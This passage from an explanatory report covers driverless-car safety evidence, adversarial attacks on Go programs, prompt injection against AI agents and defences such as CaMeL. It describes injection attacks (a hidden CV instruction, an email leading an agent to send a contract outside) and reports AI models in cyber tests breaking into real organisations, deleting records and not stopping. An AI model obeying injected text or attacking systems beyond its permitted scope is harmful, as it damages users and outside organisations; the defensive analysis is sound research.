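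The better check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car on a track. If the simulated and real results match on whether the car would crash in all 60 tests, one can be 95 per cent confident that they would differ in fewer than about 5 per cent of similar cases. The tests should be close calls, since matching results for a pedestrian 50 metres away show very little about the simulator's accuracy. Even then, the result covers only situations that can be reproduced on a track. For example, a foam dummy doesn't hesitate, make eye contact or change direction halfway across the road, as a pedestrian might.

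### What the crash records add

Real traffic has none of these problems, and automated cars have now driven far enough to provide a fairly clear record of injuries. Most of that record concerns Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

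The fullest peer-reviewed comparison of driverless and human crash rates comes from Waymo's researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Their rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 87 to 99. None of the 11 crash types studied showed a significant increase.

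Waymo has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles with the same methods. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death, which means about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. The reductions vary widely by type of crash.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
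|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's safety comparison depends as much on the human benchmark as on the company's own record. Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and state mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human figure to account for the 32 per cent thought to go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

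The choice of district has more effect. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But it is 90 per cent below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71 per cent below it in Phoenix, because the benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95 respectively. These benchmarks cover all drivers on those streets, including drunk and distracted ones.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Until federal rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes involving automated cars, whereas human drivers report only about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would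 have reported to the police. This left 159 of 736 crashes, 64 of them involving Waymo cars without a driver. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to the company's own figure.

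The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives two limits of the study. In those years Waymo did not use freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so they carry fewer people who could be hurt.

Jang (2026) measured the second point in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* by comparing federal reports on automated cars with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Among the more serious crashes, 66 per cent of those with human drivers injured somebody, against 28 per cent of those with driverless cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger inside, the share rose to 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity, although trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed. Waymo has good evidence that empty cars don't fully explain its own lower injury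 rates. Airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82 per cent.

A harder problem is that the operators write the accounts much of this research depends on. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7, apparently because it followed the operator's framing. The accounts also leave things out. In 46 per cent of the crashes for which the form named a police agency, the model inferred that nobody would have called the police, because the account never mentioned them. Teoh and colleagues used human readers, who may be harder to mislead, but the accounts came from the same source. The injury and airbag figures are more dependable, because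 companies enter them in separate fields.

These records allow a rough test of the Chandler replays, which predicted that Waymo's cars would almost never start a serious conflict but would sometimes fail to escape one that somebody else had started. The road data show the same pattern. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Jang looked at the more serious rear-end crashes of all driverless operators and found that their cars struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal by definition.

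The agreement is encouraging but loose. The replays covered fatal crashes in one Arizona city, while the road data mostly cover injuries and damage in several cities. Nobody can yet say whether the predicted 82 per cent was accurate, because that would take a count of deaths. Automated cars may also cause some rear-end crashes by braking abruptly. Jang found that they were standing still in 52 per cent of the crashes in which another vehicle hit them from behind, against 65 per cent for human drivers. That makes unexpected stops a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out hard braking just before the impact.

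A crash rate also describes only the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo notes that its present cities have no appreciable snowfall, and it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The rate is equally weak evidence about attacks, because hardly anybody has tried to make these cars crash. It also leaves out cars that block a fire engine without touching it, so a robotaxi fleet could have an excellent crash record through a night like San Francisco's power cut.

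### A perfect simulator and a missing opponent

On the road, it is hard to tell whether a surprise came from a poor model of the world or from a situation nobody tested. The first cause is absent in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and a few rules determine everything that can happen, so a computer that follows them is playing the real game and there is no fidelity gap. The leading programs learned by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, and they became stronger than any human.

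In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It wins by leading KataGo into positions where KataGo makes serious blunders, though it does not play Go well itself. The same attack beat other superhuman programs that the attacking program had never trained against, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

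KataGo's earlier record was accurate, but like a record of miles driven without a death, it supports predictions only if future conditions resemble past ones. For KataGo, that means facing similar opponents. It had faced vast numbers of opponents in self-play, but all of them played more or less as it did. None had any reason to steer towards a position that a sound player would avoid and that KataGo would misjudge.

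Adding the missing opponent to the training may well protect a program against known attacks, but the next attacker can study the improved program and may still succeed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues examined versions of the Go program KataGo that had trained against such attacks and found that the core weakness remained.

There are good reasons to expect fewer successful attacks on cars than on Go programs. An attacker in Go makes half of all the moves, can practise against the real program as often as he likes, and risks nothing by losing. Somebody who wants to crash a car controls at most a few objects in the scene and may be arrested after a failed attempt. Attacks on cars are also less certain to transfer. The Go attack worked on other programs straight away, but in the tests of traffic-sign stickers on cars, 28 of 30 combinations never worked.

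A company cannot establish facts about attackers' costs and access by improving its simulator. Even a flawless simulation of every street in San Francisco would contain only the road users its designers put there. If they modelled pedestrians on recordings of ordinary people, no simulated pedestrian would put a traffic cone on a car's bonnet.

Simulation can still help with opponents if engineers train one to beat the system, as the Go researchers did against KataGo. Simply playing well against KataGo would not have exposed its weakness. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, at least in the simulator, but a failed one shows only that this search found nothing with the computing time and moves it was allowed. Engineers can make a failed search more informative by reporting what the simulated attacker could do and how long the search ran, just as a threat model defines what a proof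 covers.

### How regulators judge a simulation

Approval authorities now have to decide how much of this evidence to accept. The UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries certify vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, can also serve countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. The rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

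Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that both drafts rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes gathering this evidence through a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing. The law firm Sidley (2026) noted that the draft technical regulation set no explicit performance figures but put significant weight on the credibility of testing and required regular internal and external audits.

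This approach has an advantage over a fixed list of tests, which makers could tune their cars to pass. But an official must judge the maker's argument while knowing far less about the simulator than the maker does. The rules therefore require virtual testing tools to meet credibility criteria, UN News reports, so the maker must justify trust in the simulator before using its results as evidence about the car.

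As the braking example suggests, a maker could truthfully report that its simulator agrees with the track in 95 per cent of tests even though it gets more than a third of close calls wrong. An official therefore needs to see the comparison for the kinds of scenario on which the safety case depends, with the size of the errors and the number of repeated runs. If the maker used accelerated testing, the official also needs the source of the natural frequencies, because an error in them directly affects the final rate.

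UN News reports that the rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. The crash records cannot show this directly, because their benchmark is the average of all drivers, including incompetent ones. Waymo uses a stricter standard in its simulations, a driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict as it develops. It says the crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. A maker can therefore compare its car with a competent driver mainly in a simulator, where the driver is also a model. If the modelled driver reacts half a second too slowly, the car will look better than it should, however realistic the simulated roads and vehicles are.

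Even with a credible simulation tool, someone must also decide which situations to simulate. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed that the regulation's definition of other road users should include animals. GlobalAutoRegs records that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and that some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss it further in July. The proposal is a small example of how the list of situations grows when someone notices an omission and others decide whether it matters.

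Much of the practical detail is in a separate document, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples and lists frameworks for the credibility of simulation among its subjects. It was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), further restructuring was expected before a working party considered it in mid-September. Until the guidance is settled and officials have some experience, two authorities could reasonably judge the same simulator differently.

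The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. The duty to monitor cars after approval could do the most to improve the rules. Makers must record safety data in each vehicle and report on the vehicle's performance in use. If authorities publish mileage as well as crashes, researchers will be able to check every maker's simulated predictions against results from real roads. At present they can attempt this only for Waymo.

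## AI agents that read text written by an attacker

Companies now sell software agents that read email and act on it. Anyone who knows the email address can choose every word of a message the agent reads, whereas an attacker on the road can change only a few things that a car sees.

An AI agent is a large language model with a set of tools. The model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A tool is an ordinary function that does a task such as searching an inbox, opening a file or sending an email. The model reads the user's request, picks a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It works with emails, web pages, documents and code, much of which strangers wrote.

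In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read, to make the model follow them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model may do so.

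The attack breaks the assumption that only the user and the developer give the agent commands. The Jeep's radio also accepted commands from strangers, but the phone carrier could block the port they came through. An email assistant's incoming mail can't be blocked in the same way, because the assistant has to read it to do its job.

### Commands and data in one stream

Websites once had a similar problem with databases. A site would build a command in the database language SQL by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor could type SQL into the name field and the database would run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The site sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, and the database never interprets that text as a command. This works for any text, so the site doesn't need a list of dangerous inputs. David C, a technical director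 at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

A language model has no such blank. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email reach it as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore commands between them. But the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model more likely to ignore those commands. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

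Filtering out hostile text is a much weaker defence than a parameterised query because an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways. Even a better filter would fail on some requests, because their wording doesn't show whether the agent should act on them. "Please send the signed contract to our lawyer" is an ordinary sentence in business email, and whether the agent should act on it depends on who wrote it and what the user has allowed that person to ask for.

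David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the chance of an attack and the harm it does. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

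### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Many researchers have nevertheless tried to make the model itself resist attacks, and have reported very low attack success rates, usually measured on a fixed set of attacks from earlier work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each defence. Ten were meant at least partly to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

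The defences fall into four groups. The first adds wording to the prompt that marks the untrusted text or repeats the user's task after it. The second trains the model on examples of attacks. The third puts a separate filter model in front of the main one to detect attacks. The fourth uses a secret check, such as whether the model can still carry out a hidden dummy task after reading the text.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
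|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96 to 98% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. MetaSecAlign's was 2 per cent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks on the same benchmark. These fixed tests measured how well each defence handled already known attacks.

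The rates in the table can't be compared with one another, because Nasr and colleagues used each defence's original test where they could. The automated attacks had ample computing time, and those on filters received the filter's confidence score after each try. A stranger who emails someone's assistant gets much less feedback, but can buy the same assistant and practise on their own account, just as someone attacking a traffic-sign reader can rent a car that uses it.

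People with less information also succeeded. In an online competition, more than 500 participants found successful attacks in every scenario the researchers evaluated. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases and the human participants in all of them. The human figure counts the participants collectively, so it is weak evidence of what one attacker could do alone, but one person who publishes a working attack can help all the others.

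Training on more attacks has had mixed results. It did not remove the core weakness of the Go program KataGo. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times over. Nasr and colleagues expect better results from training in which an attacker keeps searching for new weaknesses as the model learns, but only against the kinds of attack used in the search. They also think filters are worth having, because filters take few resources to run and stop some simple attacks.

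### Attack rates in 2026

Developers have since made their models harder to hijack, and some now publish results against stronger attackers. Anthropic's July 2026 system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 5 includes results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

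| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent. That is low for one assistant but matters more for a popular product. If an attacker sent one equally effective attack to 100,000 people whose assistants all ran on this model, and the rate held, the attacker would hijack about 200 assistants. The company that published the comparison also makes the four best models in it, so an independent test would be useful.

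Results for one model can vary widely between tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 949 cases with fixed attacks, and no attack succeeded. In Gray Swan's test, an attacker had about a one in five chance of succeeding against the same model within 15 attempts. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating their result as evidence of general robustness.

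*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 per cent, and hijacked every model at least once. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, at 0.5 per cent. But in a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, single attacks on the same model worked 4.7 per cent of the time. Most attempts in an open competition are probably poor, so the average success rate understates what a skilled attacker can do.

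Repeated attempts also help an attacker, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, an attacker would succeed 38 per cent of the time within 10 attempts and 99 per cent within 100. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. This is likely because some situations are easy to exploit and others very hard, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. The average describes neither kind of situation well, just as the average for the six sticker patterns described neither the two that fooled the car every time nor the other four.

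An agent's vulnerability also depends on its environment. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. VentureBeat also reports that in a coding test with an adaptive attacker, 7.03 per cent of single attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. The tests differ, so these results do not necessarily mean that the newer model is more vulnerable when coding.

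The best recent result is for browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic, no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, this would give 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate of attacks is below about 2.3 per cent. That bound may not hold in practice, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random and can practise on Opus 5.

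Opinion in the field has changed less than the figures have. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. David C wrote the same month that organisations should manage it as a lasting risk and beware of any product that claims to stop it. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security project OWASP still ranked it in August 2026 as the greatest risk to applications built on language models. The small number of incidents is somewhat reassuring, but the reason may only be that few agents have yet had access to anything worth stealing.

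### A plan made before the agent reads anything

Another way to defend an agent is to assume that the injection will fool the model, and to limit what the model can then do. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. One model chooses the actions and never sees untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools.

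Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to her colleague Lee. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the file contract.pdf to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads this instruction with the rest of the email and has the tools to carry it out.

1. The planning model receives only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised and sends the summary to Lee.
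2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under a name. The planning model can refer to that name but never sees the contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary. The hidden line may well fool it, but it can only return text.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with its source and with who may read it. It passes these labels on to anything the program makes from the summary.
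5. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule for that tool. Lee's address came from the user and Lee may read the supplier's emails, so the message goes out.

The program has no step that opens contract.pdf, so the outside address gets nothing. It doesn't matter how persuasive the hidden line was.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the contract to the address given in the supplier's email. This time the plan does open the file, and it takes the recipient from untrusted text. An attacker who has tampered with the email can give his own address without hiding a command in the text. The fixed plan doesn't prevent this attack, but the rules on data do. The contract's label lists the people who may read it, and a rule forbids sending a private file to anyone else, so the interpreter refuses or asks the user. It will do the same if the supplier honestly wants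 the contract sent to a new lawyer.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the property that the plan provides control-flow integrity. Let u be the user's request and d all the untrusted text that the agent reads. Then for every d,

calls(u, d) ∈ paths(plan(u))

The agent can call tools only in a sequence that the plan already allowed. Untrusted text can influence which branch the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one. This holds for every possible text, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no attack rate can show. The restriction resembles the separation that seL4 gave the helicopter.

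It also has the same gap as the helicopter's separation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed plan still lets an injection alter the contents of an email the user asked for. In the first example, the hidden line could instead cause the summary sent to Lee to list a new bank account for the supplier. The message would go to the right person by a permitted route, correctly labelled with its source, and Lee might pay the attacker.

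### What CaMeL takes for granted

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is safe. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker can trick an employee, for example with a phishing message, into giving the agent a harmful request. A user who pastes a paragraph from a web page into her request also gives the planning model a stranger's text as if it were her own.

The tools must also be trustworthy. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes postmark-mcp, a package that connected agents to an outside service. Its makers released 15 harmless versions and then added a line of code that sent data out. Even when a plan uses such a tool correctly, the tool leaks whatever it receives.

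Somebody also has to write the rules on data, and an organisation may have hundreds of tools for them to cover. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect the rules to become inconsistent and hard to audit at that scale. If a rule is missing, the interpreter will let the contract go to the attacker's address.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the interpreter can get a label wrong because it misses information that passes through a choice. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a merger. Otherwise, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though it now reveals that the email doesn't mention a merger. Programmers can fix this, but it is harder to stop a program from revealing a secret through how long it takes, how often it repeats a step or whether it reports an error.

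Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious problem when several agents work together. Companies often have one agent pass parts of a task to others that specialise in areas such as databases or messages. The team built such a system from three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. The messaging agent planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

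Each agent had kept to its plan, so the guarantee held for each one but not for the whole system. CaMeL alone therefore does not provide the composable security that the TAS-S researchers had hoped for. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one of its tools returns untrusted data.

The proposed remedy gives agents two channels for talking to each other. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of it. The other carries data that stays hidden from the receiving planner. This is similar to a parameterised query, which also keeps instructions separate from data.

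The team tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Averaged over five models, fixed attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases with no protection, in 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and in none with the two channels. Because the attacks did not adapt to the defence, the zero adds little to the argument from the design. The attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeLs are more informative, since all of them crossed from one agent to another in the way described. The team ran all the tests without rules on data, so the figures don't show how well such rules work.

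### Tasks it can no longer do

CaMeL makes agents less capable because it commits them to a plan before they have seen any data. If the supplier's email says that the figures are in last month's report, an ordinary agent can open the report. An agent under CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for that possibility. It may also continue when it should stop. In some trials, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program used them without detecting the substitution.

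Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models seem to write plans that cover more situations, so the loss may continue to shrink, but it is still large for a company whose unprotected agent is rarely attacked.

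Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds at an older model's speed. They suggest reusing plans for common requests, and report that this, together with simpler software for reading structured data, cut the time by up to half in their own tests.

They would also relax the rules for harmless actions. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and sending an email would be subject to the full rules. The agent should then interrupt its user less often, which matters for security because people who see too many warnings start approving them without reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant.

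### When the task is open-ended

A fixed plan suits requests whose steps are clear in advance, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think most requests to an email assistant are of this kind. It suits programming much less well. A coding agent that has to fix a bug runs the program, reads the error message, looks at code and documentation that other people wrote, and decides from these what to try next. Planning these steps in advance would require already knowing the cause of the bug. Help Net Security reports that 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks are coding agents.

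A planner can allow for surprises by adding branches, but each branch weakens the guarantee. Suppose a user asks her assistant to deal with today's email. The planner might write a program that pays any invoice, accepts any meeting, and sends any file someone requests. The formula still holds, because every action is in the plan, but the attacker now chooses which branch runs by choosing what kind of email to send. Once the plan allows every tool with any input, control-flow integrity rules out nothing, and only the rules on data can protect the user.

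Garby and colleagues observe that designers often relax such rules on purpose to keep a system usable, and that a reviewer should look hardest at those exceptions. For an assistant that pays invoices, the exception would let an amount and an account number from a stranger's email reach the bank. A sensible designer would allow this only for suppliers the user has paid before, or for payments below a set amount, and would then rely on those limits more than on the plan.

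Some open-ended jobs become safer when designers limit what a model can return each time it reads untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still write a file that gets wrongly included, but could do the same by sending a fake invoice, and the file can't affect how the agent treats any other file. This works because the question has a short answer, so it doesn't suit tasks such as explaining to a programmer why software crashes.

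*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a compromise for such work, in which an exploring agent reads the untrusted material and may pass only short hints to a second agent, which carries out the task. A developer can set how much the hints may contain. Longer hints let the agents finish more tasks but also give an attacker more opportunity to attack. In tests that included coding tasks, the design greatly reduced attack success and kept much of the agent's usefulness. But it has no formal guarantee, and a stronger attack may defeat it. Given the experience of the 12 earlier defences, it needs to be tested against adaptive attackers before anyone relies on it.

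Designers can also restrict what the agent has access to instead of trying to control what it does. David C, citing an online discussion, recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger. Willison's test is whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If it has all three, one injection can be enough to steal the data. Meta's version, the "Agents Rule of Two", lets an agent have any two of these without supervision and requires a human in the loop for all three.

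A coding agent can do a lot of useful work under such a rule. It can read and run anything on a machine that has no passwords and no internet connection, then hand its changes to a programmer. An injection could still make it write a subtle flaw into the code, so the protection depends on how carefully the programmer reads the changes. It also depends on the machine's limits holding even if the agent tries to get around them. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers tamper with the agent's environment so that commands on its approved list did harm. The list made the attack easier because Cursor ran those commands without asking.

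*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that when several agents share the work, giving the sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce the usefulness lost to rules on data. For example, a company might have one agent that can make payments but never reads email, and several that read email but can't make payments. Someone must still decide what information the agents that read email may pass to the one that makes payments.

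The problem is hardest when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in what it reads. If she asks it to do whatever a supplier's email says, the email's text is a command, so separating commands from data doesn't determine which sentences the agent should obey. She can limit what a supplier may ask for, and the email system can check that the message came from the supplier's account. These measures don't stop an attacker who is using that account and asks for something a supplier might reasonably want, such as a copy of the contract.

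## Security tests of AI agents that reached real systems

In a cyber evaluation, developers tell a new model to break into mock computers and record how far it gets, to learn how much damage it could do before they release it. The agent attacks because the testers tell it to, whereas an email assistant normally does harm only if a stranger's text hijacks it. In 2026, several of these tests reached real organisations because the testers were wrong about the network or about how the agent would use it.

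The exercise is usually a capture-the-flag challenge. The testers invent a company, build some of its computers and hide secret information, the flag, on one of them. The agent starts on another machine and may use any method to find the flag. The testers normally switch off the filters that block hacking in released products, to measure everything the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

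Testers who trust the containment may not bother to list the permitted targets. They rely on the assumption that

machines the agent can reach ⊆ machines the testers own

If the owner of every machine an agent can reach has asked for the attack, the agent can guess passwords on any of them without harming anyone. The same command sent to a stranger's server is a break-in, because the testers cannot consent on the stranger's behalf, whatever they write in the agent's prompt.

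### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests. It searched 141,006 runs and within a day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. Every prompt had told the model that it had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company whose test environments it was using, the test machines had a live internet connection that neither company knew about. None of the prompts had limited where the model could look for the flag.

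| Model | What its written reasoning took the target to be | Harm | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of a company's data and deleted records | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | No |
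| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, and later real | Broke into one company's application | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |

A second false assumption contributed to the first case. The testers had invented a company whose name matched a real website's address. Opus 4.7 could not reach the mock company, found the real site and treated it as the target because it was reachable and had the right name. That inference would have been sound on a closed network.

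Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. This incident went unnoticed for about seven months, while the earliest of the other three, from April, took about three months to find. By 30 July Anthropic had been in touch with two of the first three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had time to intervene.

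The first search missed the January case because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission only when it was gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test a search well. At 95 per cent confidence, a search that found all four could still be missing about half of all cases.

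### Meta and Google

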